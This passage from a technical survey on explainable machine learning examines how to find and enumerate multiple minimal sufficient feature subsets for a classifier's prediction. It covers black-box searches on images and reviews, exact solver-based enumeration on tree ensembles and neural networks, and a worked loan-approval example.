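As in those later experiments, the search hides the least important features first and then restores features in reverse order, here until the score reaches τ. After finding a subset, it hides that whole subset permanently and repeats the process on the remaining features. It stops when those features cannot bring the score to τ.

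In the loan example, the baseline applicant is 18 and fails every other condition. Hiding any one feature leaves the approval intact, so the search has to break a tie. If it hides age, then purpose, then the credit score, the balance alone is still enough for approval, so the search reports {bank} and sets the balance aside. It starts again with the other three features, hides age and purpose, and reports {credit}. Only age and purpose remain, and hiding either one leads to a refusal, so it reports {age, purpose}. These three subsets are the entire explanation set, and breaking the ties differently would only change the order in which the search finds them.

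With a neural network, unlike the loan rule, hiding more features can raise the score again. On one handwritten 9, the network's confidence fell below the 70% threshold, then recovered as more pixels were hidden. A search that stopped at the first drop would have returned a needlessly large subset, so Carter and colleagues' search hides every feature before restoring any. They prove that removing any single feature from a returned subset makes it insufficient, but under a baseline test the subset may still contain a smaller sufficient one.

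Carter and colleagues applied the search to networks that predict ratings from beer reviews. They counted an aroma prediction as positive if the predicted rating was at least 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. The median subset contained 3.9% of the words in the review. Adding words in order of LIME score until the rating reached the threshold took a median of 7.2% of the words, and 84% in the worst case. For most reviews, the search found only one or two subsets, although one enthusiastic review of a barleywine had three.

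They also studied 422 networks, each of which predicts whether a particular protein binds to a stretch of DNA. The search generally found one subset per sequence, which is unsurprising if each network has mainly learned to recognise one short binding pattern.

### Hiding groups of pixels

Backward selection is slow because it tests every remaining feature before hiding one. For a 28 by 28 pixel digit, finding one subset takes about 308,000 runs of the network. Kawano, Kutsuna and Sano (2024), in *How many views does your deep neural network use for prediction?*, reduce the cost by hiding groups of pixels. They call each resulting subset a view. Their test requires only that the original class still comes out on top, and the average training image supplies the hidden values. The search works as follows:

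1. Divide the visible part of the image into groups of similar neighbouring pixels, usually 16.
2. Hide the group whose loss changes the score of the original class least.
3. If that class still comes out on top, divide what is left into 16 new groups and repeat.
4. Otherwise, put the last group back and report the visible part as a view.
5. Hide this view and search the rest of the image, for as long as the rest still gets the original class.

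The groups shrink along with the visible part, so the search starts coarse and becomes finer. In a photograph that the network ResNet-101 classified as an Egyptian cat, the search found six views. One showed the right eye and the stripes on the face, another the left ear, and another the stripes on the body. When all six were hidden, the network classified the rest of the photograph as a butterfly.

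A search took 0.5 seconds per image with 4 groups, 8.5 seconds with 16, and 42 seconds with 32. Coarser groups leave more unnecessary pixels in each view and less of the image for further views, so the number of views depends partly on the number of groups.

Kawano and colleagues say that no group can be removed from a finished view without changing the predicted class. The stopping rule does not guarantee this, because it tests only the group whose removal changes the score least. With a thousand classes, removing a different group might lower the score further but lower the rival classes' scores even more, leaving the prediction unchanged.

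### What a disjoint search misses

Hiding each subset before looking for the next works for the loan because its three minimal subsets have no features in common. Suppose another lender approves anyone who has at least two of a steady job, savings and a guarantor. An applicant with all three has three minimal sufficient subsets, {job, savings}, {job, guarantor} and {savings, guarantor}. If the search finds {job, savings} and hides both features, only the guarantor remains, which is not enough for approval, so the search stops after one subset.

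The applicant would see no sign that the guarantor mattered, even though the guarantor belongs to two of the three alternatives. The result still meets all three of Carter and colleagues' criteria. They call the collection complete, but by this they mean only that the leftover features are insufficient. They chose disjoint subsets to keep the computation manageable and the list short enough to read.

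The second loan rule discussed earlier has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its minimal subsets are {bank}, {credit, age} and {credit, purpose}. A disjoint search finds {bank} and only one of the other two, because both of those contain credit.

The order of the search can also matter. Suppose a model accepts an input if it has features a and b, or b and c, or c and d. For an input with all four, a search that finds {a, b} first then finds {c, d}, but a search that finds {b, c} first is left with a and d, which are not enough, so it stops. Kawano and colleagues therefore note that a prediction can have more than one valid set of views.

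An image can have far more minimal sufficient subsets than a search for disjoint subsets would find. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, imagine a classifier that checks whether at least half of an image's pixels are green, and an image that is entirely green. Any half of the pixels is then a minimal sufficient subset. No image of the same size can have more such subsets, by Sperner's theorem on families of sets in which no set contains another. If the image consists of 49 patches and the classifier requires 24 green ones, there are about 63 trillion minimal sufficient subsets, but a disjoint search would find only two.

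The number of disjoint sufficient subsets found is still a lower bound on the number of minimal ones. Every sufficient subset contains at least one minimal sufficient subset, and two disjoint subsets cannot contain the same one unless the baseline alone produces the prediction. So if a search returns four disjoint sufficient subsets, at least four minimal ones exist under its test, even if all four contain unnecessary features.

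### Beam search over a grid

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, build subsets up from single patches instead of whittling the image down. They divide the image into 49 patches and score each patch with an existing heatmap method. A beam search then develops several subsets side by side, and the number of subsets it keeps at each step is its width. With a width of 3, it starts from the three highest-scoring patches. It extends each of these in 15 ways, by adding one of the 15 highest-scoring patches that the subset does not yet contain. The network scores all 45 candidates, and the search keeps the best three and extends them again. A subset is sufficient when

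g(S) ≥ 0.9 × g(N),

so the visible patches must give the original class at least 90% of the confidence that it gets from the whole image.

The search grows the subsets in parallel, so two of them can use the same patch. For the lender who wants any two things out of three, a beam of width 3 would start with {job}, {savings} and {guarantor} and could find all three pairs in the next step. But on real images this overlap produces many near-duplicates, so Shitole and colleagues counted only subsets that had no patch in common, or at most one.

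They ran the search on VGGNet, a convolutional network, using the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set and blacking out the hidden patches. For about 80% of the images, ten patches (a fifth of the picture) or fewer were enough. With the same number of patches, two standard heatmap methods explained only about half of the images.

Their figures for the number of subsets per image contradict each other. For a beam of width 15 and no shared patches, one table gives a mean of 1.87 subsets, a variance of 1.01, and two as the most common number. The next table gives one subset for 79% of images, two for 15%, three for 2% and four for 1%, which implies a mean of about 1.2 and makes one the most common number. The missing 3% of images cannot explain the difference, because they would have to average about 23 disjoint subsets each to raise the mean to 1.87, and the variance would then be above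 10. The revised version of November 2021 still contains both tables.

The percentages are probably correct. Chockler and colleagues later ran the beam search on a VGG network and 3,923 ImageNet images, and found only one subset for 83% of the images, with a mean of 1.25 per image. The "average of 2 explanations per image" in Shitole and colleagues' conclusion is therefore probably too high. But when two subsets could share one patch, the proportion of images with only one subset fell from 79% to 59%.

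### Searchlights

A fixed grid can split a region that would have been sufficient. Chockler and colleagues' tool, MultEX, works with individual pixels and looks for small regions in different parts of the image.

MultEX first ranks the pixels by causal responsibility. A feature's responsibility is 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest group of features that includes it and could overturn the prediction if all its members changed, with no member unnecessary. In the loan example, overturning the approval requires changing the credit score, the balance, and either age or purpose, so each of the four features has a responsibility of 1/3. Computing these values exactly is intractable for images, so MultEX estimates them. It divides the image into large random regions, discards those with little responsibility, subdivides the rest, and combines the results of 20 such rounds into a map.

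As the loan example shows, a responsibility ranking does not separate the alternatives, so MultEX searches the responsibility map for them. It places a circular "searchlight" at a random position and gives the network only the pixels inside. If the network returns the original label, the circle contains a sufficient subset. If not, the circle expands a set number of times, then returns to its original size and moves towards an area of higher average responsibility. Every local peak in the map may be a separate explanation, so getting stuck on one is not the problem it is for most search methods of this type.

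When a circle passes the test, MultEX removes its pixels and adds them back in order of responsibility until the label returns. It does not then check whether any of the earlier pixels have become unnecessary, so the resulting subsets are small but not always minimal. Finally, it selects as many subsets as possible while keeping their overlap below a limit set by the user. The circular shape makes it harder to find a sufficient subset whose parts lie far apart. Chockler and colleagues report finding one such subset, for a partly hidden bus, but have not studied these cases systematically.

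One of their examples shows why a single explanation may not be enough. The network ResNet50 classified a photograph of a tennis player as "racket", and MultEX found three sufficient regions. Two included parts of the racket, and the network gave "racket" a confidence of 0.23 for each. The third was a piece of the player's shorts, for which the confidence was slightly higher, at 0.25. A user who saw only one of the first two regions would reasonably conclude that the network had recognised the racket. The shorts could be another case of what Carter and colleagues call overinterpretation, although people wearing such shorts often appear next to rackets.

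Chockler and colleagues compared MultEX with beam search on the networks ResNet50, ConvNeXt (a newer convolutional network) and ViT (a vision transformer). Both tools could return up to ten non-overlapping subsets per image. The table gives the share of ImageNet images for which each tool found more than one subset, calculated from the researchers' counts.

| Network | Beam search, 90% of original confidence | MultEX, 90% of original confidence and same label | MultEX, same label only |
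|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 30% | 48% | 92% |
| ConvNeXt | 28% | 13% | 98% |
| ViT | 10% | 5% | 31% |

Chockler and colleagues conclude that MultEX finds more explanations. This held for ResNet50 at the 90% threshold and on two other image collections. But on ConvNeXt and ViT, beam search found several subsets for about twice as many images as MultEX did.

The choice of test makes a larger difference than the choice of tool. Removing the confidence requirement raises the share for ConvNeXt from 13% to 98%, and the average number of disjoint subsets for ResNet50 from 1.7 to 3.4. Chockler and colleagues infer that ConvNeXt can classify an object from a small area but needs much more of the object to classify it with high confidence. A statement such as "most images have several explanations" therefore means little unless it specifies the test.

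### The dispute over the confidence threshold

Chockler and colleagues object to the definition of sufficiency that Shitole and colleagues use in their beam search, because it depends only on the score of the original class. Suppose a network gives a whole picture a 50% probability of being a goldfinch, and gives one region 46% for "goldfinch" and 48% for "canary". The region is sufficient under this definition because 46% is more than nine tenths of 50%, but the network would classify it as a canary.

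At the 90% threshold, another class can outrank the one being explained only if the network's confidence on the whole image was 56% or lower. Above that, nine tenths of the original confidence is more than half, so no other class can have a higher probability. In Chockler and colleagues' tests with ResNet50 on ImageNet, the class being explained ranked first in 94% of cases.

They also lowered the threshold to 1%, to match the version of MultEX that has no confidence requirement. The original class then ranked first in only 2% of cases, and in one case it ranked 831st out of 1,000. They fairly describe these results as close to noise. But Shitole and colleagues set the threshold at 90%, and their argument doesn't depend on such a low value.

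Requiring only the same label has the opposite weakness. With a thousand classes, the top class can have a very low probability, which may be barely higher than that of other classes. The network's confidence was only about 25% on each of the three regions in the tennis picture. Requiring both the same label and 90% of the original confidence avoids both problems. The 48% figure for ResNet50 comes from this combined test.

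### Convolutional networks and transformers

The low figures for ViT agree with a broader comparison by Jiang, Khorram and Li (2024). *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* ran a beam search on 13 networks and 5,000 ImageNet images, with a blurred version of the image as the baseline. The paper calls a network disjunctive if it can reach a confident prediction from any of several small regions, much as the loan model can approve an applicant on the credit score or on the balance. A compositional network builds its confidence from many parts of the image, so losing one part lowers it only a little.

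To measure the difference, Jiang and colleagues removed patches one at a time from each minimal sufficient subset. The resulting smaller sets, which they call sub-explanations, are no longer sufficient because they keep less than 90% of the original confidence, but they may still keep much of it. A large number of sub-explanations indicates compositional behaviour. The last column below counts those that kept at least half of the original confidence. All figures are averages per image.

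| Network | Minimal sufficient subsets | Patches per subset | Sub-explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 (older convolutional) | 6.9 | 7.2 | 330 |
| ResNet50 (older convolutional) | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet50-C2 (same design, newer training) | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

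These counts are higher than the earlier ones for beam search, partly because Jiang and colleagues' definition lets the subsets overlap.

The networks differ most clearly in their number of sub-explanations. Ordinary transformers have thousands per image and the convolutional networks have hundreds, except for ConvNeXt, whose designers borrowed many features from transformers. Larger subsets have more parts to count, but size cannot fully explain the difference, since ConvNeXt's subsets are on average about as small as those of the newer ResNets.

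Jiang and colleagues also report that most convolutional networks have more minimal subsets than transformers, but the older ones (VGG19 and an older version of ResNet50) have fewer than any of the transformers. Newer training methods, which alter the training images in more varied ways, raised the number for ResNet50 from 6.8 to between 9.5 and 11.0. How a network was trained can therefore affect the count more than whether it is a transformer.

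Distillation, which trains one network to imitate another's outputs, provides further evidence. Transformers trained to imitate a convolutional network became more like it, with more and smaller subsets and far fewer sub-explanations. Jiang and colleagues attribute much of the contrast between the two families to normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network. Batch normalization, common in convolutional networks, uses statistics from many images at once and leads to disjunctive behaviour. Layer normalization, common in transformers, uses one image at a time and leads to compositional behaviour.

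Chockler and colleagues cite this study as evidence that the beam-search definition can produce thousands of explanations for one image, but these are sub-explanations, which by definition are not sufficient. The number of minimal sufficient subsets ranged only from 6.8 to 12.6.

The families also respond to different parts of the picture. Jiang and colleagues used a heatmap from one network to choose which pixels to reveal to another. Convolutional networks, transformers and ConvNeXt formed separate clusters, and networks in the same cluster responded to more similar features. Carter and colleagues found a comparable pattern in the beer reviews, where a subset of words that was sufficient for one type of network was typically insufficient for another, even though the two predicted ratings about equally well.

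### Do more views make a prediction more reliable?

Kawano and colleagues counted the views in all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with ResNet-101 and compared the counts with the network's accuracy. The search used only the predicted class, so it had no information about which predictions were correct.

| Views found | Share of predictions that were correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 53.8% |
| 2 | 80.8% |
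| 3 | 86.5% |
| 4 | 89.1% |
| 5 | 90.5% |
| 6 to 9 | about 92% |
| 10 or more | 93.7% |

Predictions with a single view were wrong almost half the time, while those with ten or more were wrong about 6% of the time. Two thirds of the improvement came between one view and two. The pattern held when Kawano and colleagues grouped the images' pixels differently.

They suggest that deep networks perform well partly because several views support each prediction. This is plausible, since a network that recognises a cat by its ears, eyes and stripes can still use the others when one of these is misleading. But the network's confidence could explain both the number of views and the accuracy. Confident predictions tend to be correct more often, and they can also survive the loss of more pixels, which allows more views.

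Suppose an image has 12 patches, and each visible patch adds the same amount to the original class's lead over its nearest rival. With no patches visible, the original class trails that rival by 4 points.

| Points per patch | Lead on the whole image | Patches needed to win | Disjoint views | All minimal sufficient subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 792 |
| 2 | 20 | 3 | 4 | 220 |

Doubling the value of each patch doubles the number of views, but only because the lead has grown. If predictions with larger leads tend to be more accurate, then predictions with more views will tend to be more accurate too, even if having several views does not itself improve accuracy. The total number of minimal sufficient subsets meanwhile falls from 792 to 220, so more disjoint views do not always mean a larger explanation set.

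Kawano and colleagues do compare the number of views with confidence, but across networks. They calculated the average number of views over 1,000 images for a range of convolutional networks and transformers, and found that it had a rank correlation of 0.93 with accuracy. Average confidence and two related measures of certainty had lower correlations. Confidence tracked accuracy fairly well among most of the convolutional networks, but less well once the transformers were included. It was also inflated on images the networks had seen in training, whereas the number of views changed much less.

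This is evidence that the number of views doesn't just restate average confidence. It is weaker evidence that multiple views cause good predictions. Two networks can be equally accurate but have very different confidence levels because of how they were trained. Counting views largely avoids this problem, because the test depends on which class has the highest probability, not on how high that probability is. The count could therefore be a better measure of a network's certainty than average confidence, even if having multiple views doesn't improve its predictions.

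Jiang and colleagues chose 13 networks with similar accuracy on ImageNet, yet the average number of minimal sufficient subsets in one was nearly twice that in another. A network can therefore have many more alternatives without being much more accurate. This also suggests some caution about the correlation of 0.93, but does not contradict it, because Jiang and colleagues used a stricter test and let subsets overlap.

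Separating the two explanations would require comparing images on which a single network is equally confident. If predictions made with 80% confidence were more often correct when they had five views than when they had one, the number of views would help predict correctness beyond what confidence already predicts. Kawano and colleagues' accuracy figures group the images only by number of views, so they fit either explanation. The count can still serve as a warning, since a ResNet-101 prediction with only one view is worth checking whatever the reason for its unreliability.

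## Listing every sufficient subset with a guarantee

A black-box search can find several sufficient subsets, but it cannot show that it has found them all. It also tries only a few values for the hidden features, so it cannot rule out that another value would change the prediction. Someone who has all of the model's rules or weights can get both guarantees by writing the model as logical constraints and passing them to a solver, a program that either finds values satisfying every constraint or proves that none exist. From here on, a subset counts as sufficient only under the strictest test, so "abductive explanation" and "minimal sufficient subset" mean the same thing.

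### From a model to constraints

To check whether {credit} is sufficient for the loan, we ask the solver for an applicant who has the same credit score but whom the model refuses:

- credit score = 750
- age ≤ 20 or purpose ≠ education
- credit score ≤ 700
- bank balance ≤ 50,000

The last three constraints together describe a refusal. The first and third contradict each other, so no such applicant exists and {credit} is sufficient. For {age}, the first constraint becomes age = 30, and the solver can return a 30-year-old who wants a car and has a score of 600 and a balance of 1,000, which proves that {age} is not sufficient. The solver doesn't check applicants one by one, so it can handle infinitely many possible balances.

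Other models need more constraints. A boosted tree model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and the sign of the total determines the class. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) encodes each path through a tree as a constraint requiring that if an input meets all the conditions along the path, the tree outputs the value at its end. One further constraint adds up the trees' outputs.

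*On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2023) gives an example with three trees that predict whether someone earns at least $50,000. For one person, the trees' outputs add up to −0.4073, so the model predicts a lower income. If only the person's education and working hours are fixed, the largest possible total is 0.0770 − 0.0200 − 0.0580 = −0.0010, which is still negative, so these two features are sufficient. The only other abductive explanation consists of education and marital status.

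Neural networks are harder for the solver. A ReLU unit, the most common kind, outputs its input if that input is positive and zero otherwise. The solver may have to consider both cases for each unit, so every added unit can double the number of combinations. Biradar and colleagues credit *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) with the first formal definition of abductive explanations and with encoding neural networks as mixed-integer programs, which combine linear constraints with yes-or-no variables.

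### One explanation by deletion

Once a solver can check any subset, a simple procedure finds one abductive explanation with one check per feature. It starts with all the features and goes through them in some order. It drops a feature for good if the remaining ones are still sufficient without it, and keeps the feature if the solver returns a counterexample. The result is minimal because a sufficient subset stays sufficient when features are added.

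For the loan, trying to delete features in the order age, purpose, credit, bank leaves {bank}. The reverse order drops bank and credit first and leaves {age, purpose}. The procedure can produce any abductive explanation if that explanation's features come last in the order. Repeating the deletion with random orders therefore tends to produce different explanations, but it does not show when the list is complete.

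### Contrastive subsets

A complete list requires a second kind of subset. A contrastive subset is a minimal set of features whose change can flip the prediction while all the others stay fixed. For the loan there are two:

{age, credit, bank} and {purpose, credit, bank}.

The model refuses an 18-year-old student with a credit score of 600 and a balance of 1,000. It also refuses a 30-year-old with the same score and balance who wants a car. No smaller change leads to a refusal. The model approves as long as the credit score stays the same, the balance stays the same, or age and purpose both stay the same.

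Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved that the abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive subsets, and vice versa. A hitting set of a family shares at least one feature with every member, and it is minimal if removing any of its features would leave some member unhit. In the loan example, credit and bank each appear in both contrastive subsets, so {credit} and {bank} are minimal hitting sets. Age appears only in the first subset and purpose only in the second, so the remaining minimal hitting set is {age, purpose}.

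Suppose S is sufficient and Y is contrastive. If they had no feature in common, we could flip the prediction by changing Y while keeping all of S fixed, which contradicts the sufficiency of S. So every sufficient subset hits every contrastive one. Conversely, if S hits every contrastive subset, then the features outside S contain no contrastive subset. Changing those features cannot flip the prediction, so S is sufficient. The same argument works if the features not held fixed can move only a small distance from their actual values. It can fail with a fixed baseline, because greying out one part of an image might flip the prediction and greying out more might flip it back.

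Ignatiev and colleagues took the theorem from Raymond Reiter's 1987 work on diagnosing faulty systems. Asserting both the applicant's data and a refusal produces a contradiction. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of facts about the applicant that still produces the contradiction, and a contrastive subset is a minimal set of facts that we can retract to remove it.

### Enumeration step by step

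Algorithms for listing minimal contradictions already existed, and the one that researchers most often adapt is called MARCO. In the version described by Yu and colleagues, it keeps two lists, one for each kind of subset, and repeats the following steps:

1. Choose a candidate Y that is a minimal hitting set of the abductive explanations found so far and is not yet on the contrastive list.
2. Ask the solver whether changing the features in Y can flip the prediction.
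3. If it can, add Y to the contrastive list.
4. If it cannot, the features outside Y are sufficient. Reduce them to an abductive explanation by deletion and add it to the other list.
5. Stop when there are no candidates left.

For the loan, with deletion in the order age, purpose, credit, bank, the run looks like this:

| Round | Candidate to change | Can it flip the approval? | New entry |
|---|---|---|---|
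| 1 | nothing | no | abductive: {bank} |
| 2 | {bank} | no | abductive: {credit} |
| 3 | {credit, bank} | no | abductive: {age, purpose} |
| 4 | {age, credit, bank} | yes | contrastive: {age, credit, bank} |
| 5 | {purpose, credit, bank} | yes | contrastive: {purpose, credit, bank} |

In round 2, the balance is free to change, so the algorithm cannot find {bank} again. In round 3, it must also avoid {credit}, which leaves only age and purpose. After round 5, both minimal hitting sets of the three explanations are on the contrastive list, and the algorithm stops.

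No fourth explanation can exist. It could not contain any of the first three, because then it would not be minimal. It would therefore leave out at least one feature from each of the three, and the features it left out would include every feature of one of the two contrastive subsets. But a sufficient subset must share a feature with every contrastive subset, so the fourth subset would not be sufficient.

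The run takes 14 solver checks, including those for deletion, only two fewer than checking all 16 subsets. The advantage grows with the number of features, because each abductive explanation takes at most n + 1 checks and each contrastive subset takes one, however many other subsets there are.

MARCO can also work the other way round, proposing hitting sets of the contrastive subsets and testing whether they are sufficient. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* uses a related method to find a smallest explanation, always proposing a smallest hitting set of the sets collected so far. Every abductive explanation must hit all of these sets, so the first proposal that passes the test is as small as possible.

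### How long the list can get

No minimal sufficient subset contains another, and this alone limits how many there can be. Put the n features in some order and add them one at a time to an empty set. Along the way, the growing set can equal at most one minimal sufficient subset. A particular subset of k features appears in a fraction 1/C(n, k) of all possible orders, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from n. This fraction is smallest when k is half of n, rounded down if necessary, so there is room for at most

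C(n, ⌊n/2⌋)

minimal sufficient subsets. This is the limit that Sperner's theorem sets. It is 252 for 10 features and 184,756 for 20.

The all-green image described earlier reaches the limit, and a loan approval model can too. Suppose the model approves anyone who meets at least five of ten conditions, and an applicant meets all ten. Any five conditions form an abductive explanation, so there are 252 such explanations. Changing any six can cause a refusal, so there are 210 contrastive subsets.

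Even a short list can take a long time to complete. Suppose 20 yes-or-no features form ten pairs, and the model approves if both answers in any pair are "yes". An applicant with 20 "yes" answers has ten abductive explanations, one for each pair. But a refusal requires a "no" in every pair, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 contrastive subsets, and MARCO has to record them all before it can stop. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026), which applies the same method to simple machines that accept or reject strings, also notes that the second list can be exponentially long.

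Knowing one explanation does not make the next one easy to find. Chockler and colleagues prove that the decision problem for a different explanation is DP-complete, as it is for the first. Problems in the class DP require showing both that one thing exists and that another does not. To prove that a subset is an abductive explanation, for example, one must show that no values of the other features flip the prediction, and that some values do flip it if any one feature in the subset can also change.

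The proof by Chockler and colleagues treats the whole image as the explanation already known. This adds no information, so a method for finding a different explanation could also find a first one. However, the whole image is rarely minimal, so the proof doesn't show whether knowing a minimal explanation would help find another. They state the result for images with a fixed masking colour, not for the strictest test.

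Under the strictest test, finding a second explanation is not much harder than finding the first. Any other abductive explanation must leave out at least one feature of the first, so we can free each of those features in turn and check whether the remaining features, held fixed, are sufficient. If they ever are, deletion produces a second explanation from them. Otherwise, the first explanation is the only one. A third explanation must leave out a feature from each of the first two, and the combinations to check can multiply with every explanation found, which is why the algorithm needs hitting sets.

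### How far exact enumeration reaches

Ignatiev and colleagues made the first complete lists in 2020, using boosted tree models with 50 trees per class, each with a depth of at most three. The table gives averages per prediction.

| Dataset | Abductive explanations | Contrastive subsets | Solver checks | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 1.8 | 2.0 | 16 | 0.1 |
| Compas | 2.5 | 4.6 | 27 | 0.1 |
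| Spambase | 8.1 | 10.6 | 75 | 2.9 |
| Adult | 9.4 | 11.9 | 88 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism | 16.4 | 21.1 | 157 | 1.0 |
| German Credit | 59.2 | 66.8 | 748 | 16.9 |

For German Credit, listing the explanations took about 750 checks instead of a search through more than a million subsets. The average of 59 explanations is a tiny fraction of the theoretical limit of 184,756, but still far more than a loan applicant could use.

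Theoretical running times can also be much too pessimistic. According to *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025), most explanation problems for tree ensembles can be solved in polynomial time if the number of trees is fixed, but finding the smallest sufficient subset is an exception. Even for the solvable problems, the time grows as mᵏ for k trees with m leaves each. For 50 trees with eight leaves each, that is about 10⁴⁵ steps, yet the solver took only seconds on models at least that large.

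Listing every explanation takes much longer for images. Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey listed every abductive explanation for boosted trees on 11 tables with up to 15 features and on images of 10 × 10 pixels. For 28 × 28 images, they accepted whatever explanations the algorithm had found after two hours.

Yu, Farr and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution*, timed how long an algorithm took to list every explanation for each of 75 small images and short texts. It averaged 54 minutes when it proposed abductive explanations, with a range from two seconds to eight hours, and more than five hours when it proposed contrastive subsets, as in the loan run. However, the contrastive version found more varied explanations at the start, so Yu and colleagues began with it and switched to the abductive version partway through, which took 58 minutes on average. They also proved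 that even with a complete list of contrastive subsets, all of them pairs, computing the share of abductive explanations that contain a given feature is #P-hard, roughly as hard as counting all the solutions to an NP-complete problem.

*Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (Takemura, Otani and Inoue, 2026) tested single decision trees and random forests, in which many trees vote, on 20 datasets with a limit of 100 seconds per prediction. For single trees, both its method and an older tool, PyXAI, listed every abductive explanation in every case. Listing them is much easier for single trees because checking a subset only requires looking for a path to a different outcome that is compatible with the fixed values, as *On Efficiently Explaining Graph-Based Classifiers* (2021) shows.

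For forests of 100 trees, however, PyXAI always found one abductive explanation, while the new method found one in 58% of cases. To compile complete lists, Takemura and colleagues used majority explanations, which fix enough conditions to guarantee the votes of more than half the trees. This also guarantees the forest's prediction, but it can require unnecessary conditions, because a forest can keep its majority even if different trees form it for different inputs. PyXAI completed the list in 0.4% of cases and the new method in 6.4%.

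In the cases it finished, the new method found an average of 1,392 majority explanations for German Credit and more than 133,000 for the ad_data dataset. These averages leave out unfinished cases, and PyXAI and the new method may have finished different ones. On one dataset, the average was 28 for PyXAI and 48,203 for the new method, so we can learn little about a typical prediction from these counts.

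Listing only the smallest contrastive subsets, the smallest sets of features whose values can be changed to flip a decision, is more manageable. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) first converts a forest into a logical circuit that makes these subsets easier to find. The method worked for forests of at least 50 trees on 12 of 19 datasets. On 17 of the 19, a decision had fewer than ten of these subsets on average.

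### Neural networks

Work on neural networks still focuses on finding one explanation per prediction, usually allowing only small changes to the other features. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) reports that earlier methods struggled beyond small inputs or networks with tens of ReLU units. Its method reuses work from one check to the next, which makes sense because the checks differ only in which features are fixed (*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, 2026). The method produces explanations for networks with hundreds of thousands of units, but with weaker guarantees of minimality.

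Neural additive models are an exception, because their structure makes even a smallest explanation easy to find. Such a model computes

F(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ),

where each fᵢ is a small neural network that sees only one feature. Suppose F(x) is positive and the model predicts "yes". Let Δᵢ be the most that the score can fall when feature i changes. A subset is sufficient exactly when the Δᵢ of all the features outside it add up to no more than F(x).

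Say the score is 4.5 and the four features have Δ values of 4, 2, 2 and 1. If deletion starts with the first feature, it uses up almost the whole margin and has to keep the other three. If it starts with the smallest Δ, it can free that feature and one with a Δ of 2, and keep only two. Neither subset can lose another feature and stay sufficient, so both are minimal, but only the second has the fewest features possible.

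Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, therefore rank the features by Δ, then use binary search to find where to cut the list. They compare this with ordinary deletion in a fixed order. Each cell gives the average number of features kept and the average time.

| Dataset | Ranked by Δ | Ordinary deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.0; 36 s | 16.6; 635 s |
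| Credit | 3.8; 133 s | 12.4; 474 s |
| FICO HELOC | 5.6; 318 s | 15.6; 146 s |

Bassan and colleagues also replaced each proof with 1,000 evenly spaced test values. This took only five to seven seconds and gave even smaller subsets, but a solver could confirm only 31% of them as sufficient on Credit and 25% on FICO HELOC. The tests missed values where the score dropped sharply.

The method returns one explanation, but if the Δ values are known exactly, checking any other subset takes only addition. Further explanations can therefore be listed without using the solver again, though the list can be exponentially long.

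All this depends on the features not interacting. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) studies models in which each small network takes a few features as input. It proves that finding a smallest sufficient subset is as hard for these models as for general neural networks, even if the number of features per small network is capped. In the worst case, it takes exponentially many solver checks.

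One way around this is a stricter test that takes the worst case of each component separately. Suppose two components share a feature. At one value of that feature they contribute −2 and 3, and at the other, 3 and −2. The total is 1 either way, so the feature can vary freely. The stricter test adds the two worst cases to get −4, so it keeps the feature. Every subset that passes the stricter test is sufficient, but it may be larger than necessary. In experiments on nine benchmarks, Refaeli and colleagues still obtained much smaller explanations than ordinary deletion did, often in less time.

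### What an unfinished list guarantees

MARCO can stop at any time, and every entry already on its lists is correct. If it has found 40 abductive explanations, each is sufficient and minimal, and the prediction has at least 40. Any abductive explanation it has not yet found must contain at least one feature from each contrastive subset on its list. Ignatiev and colleagues note that if a contrastive subset consists of a single feature, that feature belongs to every abductive explanation. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) adds that a feature appears in some abductive explanation if and only if it appears in some contrastive subset.

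Suppose we run the loan example in the other direction and stop after finding {age, credit, bank} and {purpose, credit, bank}. We have not yet found an abductive explanation, but we know that each of the four features appears in at least one, and that any explanation with neither the credit score nor the balance must include both age and purpose.

However, a feature missing from both unfinished lists may still belong to an explanation that the algorithm has not reached. The explanations found so far are also not a random sample, because each new candidate depends on the earlier results. If credit appears in half of them, it may not necessarily appear in half of the complete list.

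The solver can also run out of time on a single check. De Palma and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that classifies breast tumours from nine features. Ordinary deletion shows that features 1 to 5 and feature 8 can vary together without changing the prediction, and finds a counterexample for feature 6. The solver times out on features 7 and 9, so they are kept as a precaution. The resulting set, {6, 7, 9}, is certainly sufficient but may not be minimal.

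Their alternative marks feature 7 as unknown and lets it vary in the remaining checks. The solver then finds counterexamples for features 8 and 9, so the result is {6, 7, 8, 9}, with only feature 7 unresolved. This separates features with a known counterexample from those the solver could not resolve. But the subset {6, 7, 9} is already sufficient, so {6, 7, 8, 9} is not an abductive explanation. The counterexample for feature 8 depends on letting feature 7 vary too.

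## What sampling-based attribution scores can and cannot reveal

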